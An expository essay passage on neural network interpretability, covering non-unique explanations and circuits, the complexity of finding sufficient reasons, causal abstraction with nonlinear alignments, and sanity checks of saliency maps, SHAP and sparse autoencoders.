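The volume hypothesis is compatible with gradient descent adding several points of accuracy, and with large volumes helping only when the architecture suits the data. It would be wrong if typical networks that fit the training data remained far less accurate than those found by gradient descent, however much data there was. Those who credit the optimiser can accept that random sampling does much better than guessing, as long as gradient descent keeps a substantial lead at realistic scale. Those who credit the data must also credit the architecture and the optimiser, because shallow networks and lazy training failed on the same hierarchical data.

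The random hierarchy model would allow a direct test, which none of these studies ran. With L = 2, s = 2 and m = n_c = 8, a deep network should need about 512 examples, within the 600 that Pakman and colleagues could handle. One could estimate the test accuracy of typical networks that fit the training data and compare it with that of networks trained by gradient descent, using the same architecture. If generalisation comes mostly from the architecture, both accuracies should rise at about the same number of examples. If it comes mostly from the optimiser, randomly sampled networks that fit the data should still be near chance when gradient descent has learned the task.

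Repeating the test with uninformative low-level groups would reveal even more. Gradient descent fails on that version because it has no partial signal to follow, but guess and check needs only a reasonable chance that random weights compute the right function. If typical networks that fit the training data generalised on that version, good solutions would fill most of the volume and gradient descent would be missing them. If they failed too, the architecture would have no useful preference for hierarchical functions as such, and its success on the original task would depend on the partial signal in the data.

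## Can a faithful description be unique and short?

Theorists also disagree about what an explanation of a trained network can be. Someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a ship usually expects one answer short enough to read. A causal test or a proof can show that a description is faithful, but not that it is the only faithful description or that anyone could find a short one in a reasonable time.

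### Two correct reasons for one decision

A decision can have more than one sufficient reason. When a network computes "or", for example, either input alone is a sufficient reason for choosing class 1 at (1, 1), and the deletion algorithm returns one or the other depending on the order in which it tries the inputs.

This matters when someone chooses which reason to report. Suppose class 1 means refusing a loan, x1 is a low income and x2 is a postcode. The lender could truthfully give the low income as a sufficient reason and never mention the postcode.

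Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prefer the sufficient reason with the fewest features, since it is the most informative. This doesn't single out one reason in the "or" case, where both reasons have one feature, and in larger cases many more reasons can tie. If a network chooses class 1 when at least 10 of its 20 binary inputs are on, and all 20 are on, then any 10 of them form a smallest sufficient reason. There are 184,756 such sets, and no input belongs to all of them. Contrastive explanations aren't always unique either. The "or" decision has only one, both inputs together, but the 20-input decision has 167,960, because switching off any 11 inputs changes the class.

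Explaining the whole classifier instead of one decision gives a unique answer, but rarely a short one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that only one minimal set of features is sufficient for every input at once. This set contains every feature that ever affects the decision, which means both features for "or" and possibly every pixel for an image classifier.

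### Several circuits in one network

Circuits have the same problem. Hadad and colleagues use an example with six components to show why deleting components one at a time can fail. The components output x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The network combines all six outputs by exclusive-or, so everything cancels except x2.

Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 compute x2 correctly on every input. Five of these have no superfluous components. One contains only the component that outputs x2, and each of the other four pairs a copy of x1 with a copy of x1 ⊕ x2. A researcher who found the single component would conclude that the network reads x2 directly, while one who found a pair would conclude that it recovers x2 by cancelling x1. Both circuits match the network perfectly and share no components. Someone who instead deleted components from the full network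 one at a time would find that five of the six matter.

Asking for a minimal circuit narrows the choice only if "minimal" has a strong enough meaning. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example in this network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | x2 and both copies of x1 |
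| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | One copy each of x1 and x1 ⊕ x2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit is smaller | x2 alone |

Even the whole network is quasi-minimal. Only one circuit here meets the strongest condition, but if a second component also output x2, more than one circuit would meet it.

### Several algorithms for one circuit

Researchers who agree on the components can still disagree about the algorithm. In the exclusive-or network f, the "difference" algorithm failed 5 of the 16 interchange interventions when the first hidden unit stood for "the inputs differ". It passes all 16 under a different alignment, in which the variable is u = h1 − 2h2, a combination of the two hidden units h1 and h2. At the four binary inputs u is 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the network's score is u − 0.5. If we copy u from one run into another and leave the direction at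 right angles to it unchanged, the network gives the source run's answer every time, as the "difference" algorithm predicts. The "or, but not and" algorithm also passes all 16 tests, under the original alignment.

On binary inputs, the two accounts can fairly be considered compatible, since one describes what the output layer receives and the other how the hidden units produce it. The "difference" algorithm is false for other inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), u is 1 and f assigns class 1 even though the inputs are equal.

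The ambiguity extends beyond f. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that many algorithms can be aligned to one network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite this work and ask what happens if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated.

### When the alignment does the work

The alignment for u was a rotation of the hidden layer, which is a linear map. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, and prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The result covers interventions that copy values from other runs, which are the ones researchers normally use. It has five assumptions:

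- The possible inputs can be listed, as digital images can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

A layer with two units and four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, illustrates the construction. We choose a map that turns the activations for input k into the pair (k, k). Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can compute any variable of any algorithm from the first one. Copying that coordinate from input 2 into the run on input 3 gives (2, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can translate it back into any activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The same method works for all 12 mismatched pairs. The algorithm then passes every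 test, but the map contains all of its logic.

The assumption that different inputs produce different activations matters, and f violates it. Its hidden units have the values 1 and 0 at both (0, 1) and (1, 0). Consider an algorithm that stores x1 and then compares it with x2. If we take (0, 1) as the base and copy the stored value from (1, 0), the algorithm compares 1 with 1 and predicts class 0. But the two runs of f have identical activations, so copying any part of one into the other changes nothing, and f still predicts class 1. No map can therefore make this algorithm match f. In general, we can rule out some accounts of a network that discards information, as ReLU layers often do. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting the assumption, and prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet it in exact arithmetic.

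Their experiments show that such maps can be learned as well as constructed. They trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of items either both match or both differ. With linear maps, the algorithms that compare the items in a pair fit much less well in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables sit earlier in the network. With a flexible nonlinear map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables sit. The most flexible map reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy even in networks with random weights.

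They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the model must name the other person mentioned earlier. The algorithm stores the order in which the names occur and uses it to choose a name. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm nearly perfectly throughout training. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes a network that succeeds at the task.

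The exception was an algorithm for the pairs task that first copies one item, which stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the hidden layers did contain the item, and they attribute the result to the limited capacity of their map. If they are right, failing to find an alignment is weak evidence against an algorithm, just as finding one with an unrestricted map is weak evidence for it.

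### How hard it is to find a short explanation

Even if we agree on what to look for, finding it may take too long. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question about a model's decisions, if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first class. In their setting, all features are 0 or 1. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

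| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Network without hidden layers | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give class 1? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

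A "yes" to an NP-complete question is quick to check given the right example, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete question, a "no" is quick to check given a counterexample. Σ₂-complete questions, which are believed to be harder, nest one search inside another. Finding a small sufficient reason means searching through sets of features and, for each set, ruling out every counterexample. With 20 features, trying everything means checking 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, because each feature is either fixed, free and set to 0, or free and set to 1. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the number is about 10^374. #P-complete questions ask for a count, which can be hard even when finding a single example is easy.

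The table supports the common opinion that trees and linear models are easier to explain than deep networks, but it does not rank trees against linear models. Small sufficient reasons are easy to find for a network without hidden layers, because one can sort the features by how much they support the decision, but hard to find for a tree. Counting is easy for a tree and hard for a network without hidden layers. Barceló and colleagues also find that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain by changing features than networks with 36, provided that the weights are limited in size and an unproven assumption of a standard kind holds.

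Checking a sufficient reason is hard because ReLU networks can represent any logical formula. For binary inputs, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not" and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "and". If a network outputs class 1 exactly when a formula is true, then the empty set is a sufficient reason for putting an input in class 0 only if the formula is never true. A fast way to check sufficient reasons could therefore be used to decide whether any logical formula can be satisfied, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

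### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how hard it is to find circuits in fully connected networks. Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's answer on one input is NP-complete, and finding one that does so on every input is Σ₂-complete. The difficulty remains when the network is shallow, and even approximating the smallest circuit is hard. It is also hard to find a few units whose removal changes the answer, or whose activations can be patched to produce a chosen answer.

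It is easier to describe a network faithfully on one input than on all inputs. This difference helps explain a common failure, in which a circuit matches the network on a test set but not on other inputs. Researchers have been able to solve the easier problem, although they want a description that holds for all inputs.

Some useful tasks are easy. We can quickly find units that are strongly active on one set of images and weakly active on another, and might look for the crocodile network's "teeth" neuron this way. Checking whether a behaviour survives the loss of any combination of ten suspect units takes at most 1,024 trials. Quasi-minimal circuits are also easy to find for a given input. The whole network works and the empty circuit usually does not, so if we remove components in a fixed order, some single removal must break the circuit. Binary search locates such a removal in about ten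 tests for 1,000 components. Adolfi and colleagues think that current search methods find such circuits, which would explain why the results are often useful but larger than necessary and unreliable on new inputs.

### Easier questions about the whole classifier

Requiring a guarantee for every possible input can make an explanation very large, so many researchers now accept one that holds with probability at least δ. Under this weaker requirement, fixing another input can lower the probability that the class stays the same. Take the exclusive-or decision at (1, 1), which is class 0, and suppose each input is on with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The table gives the probability that the class stays the same when we fix some inputs and draw the rest at random. The last column averages this probability over all decisions.

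| Inputs fixed | Decision at (1, 1) | Average over all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With δ = 0.8, the deletion algorithm starts with both inputs. Removing either one lowers the probability for this decision to 0.10, so the algorithm stops and returns both, although the empty set would have been enough. In the last column, fixing more inputs never lowers the value, so the algorithm can safely stop once no single removal is allowed. It returns one input in that case.

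Bassan and colleagues prove that this difference is general. When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, one can quickly find a minimal explanation of a neural network's average behaviour, but finding one for a single decision is NP-hard. If the features are also independent, a simple greedy search finds an explanation of average behaviour whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest possible. For single decisions, no fast method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even when the dataset has only one example.

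This helps someone auditing a classifier much more than it helps a person whose loan the classifier refused. Average explanations also need not be unique. In the example, either input alone is a correct average explanation. With n features, the number of minimal explanations can grow almost as fast as 2^n.

### What hardness in the worst case leaves open

All these hardness results show that no fast method works on every network. But the proofs use networks built to encode logical puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. The exponential zigzag discussed earlier was also a special construction that did not represent ordinary networks, since a little noise destroyed most of its teeth. Programs that solve logical formulas do well on many practical problems, even though the general problem is hard, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for the NP-complete circuit questions.

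However, nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they read the experiments so far as evidence against it. The running times reported earlier, minutes or hours for exact tools on small image classifiers, could reflect either a hard problem or immature software. It would help to measure how running time grows with size across networks trained on the same task, and to identify which property of a network controls that growth.

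### What the replies cost

Restricting alignments to linear maps blocks the construction that fits any algorithm to any network. It also gives more believable results, since how well linear maps fitted the language models roughly tracked how well the models did the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which researchers are still trying to find out, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored nonlinearly. They admit that they cannot formally justify their own preference for linear maps. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique algorithm, as the rotation of f's hidden layer showed.

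Another reply is to demand correct predictions on new inputs. This is the most promising reply, because an explanation should predict new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data, the alignment failed. However, the same kind of map had passed ordinary tests on held-out examples, even for untrained networks. The new inputs must therefore differ from the training data in a way that a memorising map cannot handle, and someone has to decide which differences are fair. A true account can also fail such a test if the map had too little data to learn from.

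One could instead accept several explanations and report all of them, or only what they share. For "or" at (1, 1), reporting them all is easy and more honest than choosing one. For the 20-input network, the full list is useless and the shared part is empty. Adolfi and colleagues consider a weaker kind of shared part, a set of components that overlaps every sufficient circuit. In the six-component network, the smallest such sets have three components, for example x2 and both copies of x1. Disabling all three would break every correct circuit, but finding such sets is NP-hard in general.

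The remaining reply is to build networks that are easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding small sufficient reasons is hard even with one hidden layer, so making networks shallow is not enough. But for neural additive models, the algorithm of Bassan and colleagues makes the smallest sufficient reasons practical to find. The verifier calculates how far each feature can lower the score, but only precisely enough to rank the features. Features in these models cannot interact, which probably rules out most of what makes an image classifier accurate.

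*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) keeps a more general network and trains it to output a short sufficient reason with each prediction. This is faster than searching for a reason, but the proposed reason may not be sufficient, and checking it is still coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The training also produces a new network, so the method cannot explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

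## How practical transparency tools fare against the formal standards

Engineers who want to know why a large network made a decision can rarely wait for a verifier or a proof, so they use faster tools that work on networks of almost any size but carry no guarantee. Some score the inputs, and others look for meaningful quantities in the hidden layers. Tests since 2018 suggest that many of these tools show something narrower than what their users want to know.

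### Scores for the inputs

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. The simplest is the gradient saliency map, which shows the slope ∂f/∂x_i of a logit at every pixel, or how the logit would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. For a ReLU network, the map is one row of the matrix A in the local affine formula, so it is exact, but only within the current linear region.

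Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several variants. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero whenever it passes a gradient back through a ReLU. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of image areas. Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x̄, such as a black image, and averages the slope along the straight line between them:

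IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), so they divide the difference between the two outputs among the pixels.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, also divide up a total. Let v(S) be the output we expect when we know only the features in S. A feature's score is the average amount by which it raises v when it joins the others, over all orders of joining:

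φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over the sets without feature i. The sum has 2^(n−1) terms, so tools approximate it. The best known is SHAP, whose original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. It takes v(S) to be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary.

The exclusive-or network f has a score of −0.5 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). On the straight line from the first point to the second, the slope in each input is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second half, so integrated gradients gives each input ½ − ½ = 0. For Shapley values with missing inputs set to 0, x1 raises the score by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so its average contribution is also 0.

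| Method, applied at (1, 1) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley, missing inputs set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, missing inputs averaged over 0 and 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Changing either input flips the decision, yet two standard methods give both inputs a score of zero. The scores correctly divide the difference between the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is zero, but they don't show that the inputs are irrelevant. Guided backpropagation gets the sign wrong because it discards the −2 through which the second hidden unit lowers the output. The Shapley values here depend only on the outputs at the four binary input pairs, so they are the same for f and the other exclusive-or network, g.

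### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The paper proves that such inferences can be worthless for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up functions of single features, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model.

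Suppose someone sees only the attributions and must decide whether the model's output rises or falls as one feature moves within a small window around its present value. The theorem is that the lowest probability of a correct answer over all rising models, plus the lowest over all falling models, is at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The same limit holds for any other pair of behaviours within the window, such as changing and staying constant.

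The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the window, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the window with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

The idea of the proof is clear with one feature, where completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(b) for a baseline b. If one function rises through the value 1 at x = 1, another falls through it, and both equal 1 at b = 0, both get a score of 0. We can give them any other score by changing their values at 0, without affecting their behaviour near x = 1.

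This result covers the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. On simple tabular data, gradients and other local methods sometimes did better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the features were single pixels, and people usually read a saliency map by its larger areas.

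Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. At (1, 1), two extra evaluations of f are enough to learn that changing either input alone can flip the class. They also prove that the plain gradient can reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output, while complete and linear methods may fail to do so.

Another response is to build the attributions into the network. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, regard explanations computed after the fact as rationalisations. In their networks, the output is a constant plus the sum of π_i(x)·z_i, where the z_i are readable features such as pixels and a deep network computes the coefficients π_i, so the attributions produce the prediction. But one version classified pictures of simple shapes accurately while its coefficients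 located the shapes barely better than chance. Versions with a better-suited design located them well. These versions beat Grad-CAM before the researchers tuned a cut-off for each method, but needed extra training techniques to match it afterwards. The formula also doesn't explain how the deep network arrives at its coefficients.

### The dispute over Shapley scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to SHAP on logical grounds in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. They proved that for any number of features above a small minimum, some Boolean functions have Shapley values that mislead about which features are relevant.

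*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which Shapley values assign all the credit to an irrelevant feature and none to the one that determines the output. A model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x2 = 0 and 1.5 if x2 = 1. At (1, 1), the only sufficient reason is x1, because fixing it determines the output whatever x2 is. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with x1 known, 1.25 with x2 known and 1 with both known. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore ½(0.25) + ½(−0.25) = 0, and that of x2 is ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25.

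Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, constructed continuous models with the same fault and proved that it also occurs in arbitrarily smooth models, so such examples do not depend on abrupt jumps in the output.

Their remedy, also the subject of *The Explanation Game* (2025), keeps Shapley's formula but redefines v(S) as 1 if S is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. For exclusive-or at (1, 1), each input gets ½. Létoffé and colleagues measured how similarly this version and SHAP rank the features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.0 on 20 MNIST digits.

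A defender of SHAP can reply that x2 matters in the example because learning that x2 = 1, before knowing x1, raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and SHAP is designed to measure changes in expectation. I think the two scores are compatible because they measure different kinds of importance, and the low agreement on MNIST doesn't show which kind a user needs. But a SHAP score of zero doesn't guarantee that a feature is irrelevant in the logical sense, so a user can't conclude from it that the feature played no part in the decision.

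### Checks against random networks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic test in 2018, based on the idea that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if we destroy what it has learned. They took an Inception network trained on ImageNet, randomised its weights layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. In a separate test inspired by the random-label experiment, they compared a network trained on true labels with one trained on shuffled labels.

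Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially and passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, no matter how many layers were random. The exclusive-or network shows how this can happen. If we replace the −2 in f with −0.1, the class at (1, 1) changes, but guided backpropagation still gives each input a score of 1 because it discards any negative weight there.

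Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores no longer correlated with the original ones. The method multiplies the slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the outline of the picture remains visible even when the slopes are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues noted that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces similar pictures. A map that looks sensible is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

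Later work made the test less clear-cut. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on how one randomises the weights, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that it also depends on the images. On pictures that combined two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers still use the checks, for instance on object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) and on a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The checks are useful for rejecting a method, but passing is weak evidence in its favour, because a program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, as long as different weights gave different patterns.

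### Concept probes and sparse autoencoders

Other tools look inside the network. To build a concept probe, researchers collect a layer's activations h on examples with and without some concept, such as stripes, and fit

probability of the concept = sigmoid(w·h + b).

If the probe is accurate on new examples, one can read the concept off the layer along the direction w. According to Barez and colleagues, such studies from 2016 to 2019 catalogued in detail what networks' activations contain, but not what the networks use.

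A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They rest on the idea that a layer of n units stores many more than n features as overlapping directions, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoder rewrites h as a combination of m learned directions, the columns of W_dec:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activation vector h, which has n entries, by a weighted sum ĥ of m learned directions with weights z_j. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most of the z_j at zero. The number of directions m is often 16 to 64 times n. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction and try to name it. Most of this work concerns language models.

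Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders learn the true directions. They built each artificial activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. All four autoencoder designs had the correct number of directions and the correct target sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network. Three designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of these came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values for every input, found 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, the fourth design found 43% and the other three found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent features.

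For real activations there is no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines in the spirit of the 2018 checks. They trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion weights, after fixing part of each autoencoder at random values or keeping it close to them. Their headline comparison is this:

| Measure | Constrained baseline | Fully trained |
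|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, as scored by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Whatever full training adds therefore hardly raises scores on the standard measures. But not all the baselines were as random as the comparison implies. In one, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A unit vector can meet that condition and still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction.

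Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Another language model described each direction, and they scored the description by how well it predicted where the direction was active. In the larger models, directions from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. However, directions from random networks were mostly active on one or a few particular tokens, whereas in later layers those from trained networks were active on a wider range. A direction that is active only on one word is easy to describe, so it can score well without reflecting anything the network learned.

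Simple probes also outperform autoencoders when labels exist. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested both on artificial data with known features. Separate probes for each of the 4,096 most frequent features reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found a similar gap in language models. The comparison favours probes because they are trained on the correct labels. The remaining argument for autoencoders is that they might find features nobody thought to label, which none of these scores measures directly.

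### Useful without being complete

A tool can help engineers without explaining a network completely. If a saliency map highlights a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, they have a reason to remove the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, they have found a fault, even if the map has theoretical defects. A probe that flags problems is useful for monitoring if its error rates are low enough on realistic inputs, even if nobody knows how the network uses the information the probe detects.

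In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions people would not otherwise have made, for some purpose beyond interpretability. They assess how precisely a study specifies the action and how well it has tested the benefit. They cite a robot-learning project that estimated how each training demonstration influenced the robot's behaviour and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the data. They admit that such successes are a small part of the literature. In a benchmark they cite, ordinary prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

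*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a different standard, requiring claims about a network's mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It rates networks that base their predictions on concepts chosen by experts above autoencoder directions. In one study, predictions about arthritis from knee X-rays improved significantly when experts corrected those concepts. Adjusting an autoencoder direction often changes several behaviours at once, or works on only some inputs. For example, a direction linked to refusing requests, found on chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

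The two positions are closer than they sound, and Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers. But an explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose an engineer thinks that the second hidden unit of f detects equal inputs, and sets it to zero to make the network choose class 1 at (1, 1). The repair works, so the idea was actionable. It is also false, since the inputs are equal at (0, 0) and the unit is off there. Anyone who used it to predict the effect of the repair at (0, 0) would be wrong. Usefulness may be enough for a single repair that one can test thoroughly, but I think the stricter standard of Lee and colleagues is right when someone wants to rely on an explanation for untested inputs.

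### What theory has yet to supply

Simon and colleagues propose that learning mechanics should be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. A theory of training describes quantities too basic to show that a direction in a network's activations represents "teeth". But it could derive or refute four assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted. Interpretability also gives theorists specific findings to explain, such as the sines and cosines in networks that learn modular addition.

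*Linear representation* is the assumption that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations. Researchers test it with linear probes and by moving activations along the directions they find. Lee and colleagues describe the uneven results. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data in which the assumption was true, and three of four designs still missed nearly every direction, so failing to find directions is weak evidence that they don't exist.

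*Locality* is the assumption that a feature or circuit occupies a particular part of the network. Researchers test it by disabling or replacing components. The bracket-closing mechanism in Pythia-1B supports the assumption, since it involves a minority of the components. The CIFAR-10 circuits with guaranteed patching robustness are evidence against it, since they kept nearly the whole network. No theory predicts which behaviours will be local, or by which standard.

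*Sparsity* means that each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs. An autoencoder cannot test whether a network is sparse, because its training penalty imposes sparsity. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already be sparse in this sense and that even a random network preserves this sparsity. If so, some of the sparsity researchers find comes from the data rather than from training.

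*Compositionality* means that networks build complex computations out of simpler ones. Interchange interventions test whether a network does this in the way a proposed algorithm specifies. Results from networks that learned modular addition or the random hierarchy model support compositionality, but both tasks have a known structure, unlike recognising photographs.

Nobody has derived any of these assumptions from the training equations of a realistic network. Practitioners would probably benefit most from a theorem stating which data and architectures produce activations that are sparse sums of directions, and when an autoencoder is guaranteed to find those directions. They could then check the theorem's conditions before trusting the labels they give to the directions the autoencoder returns.
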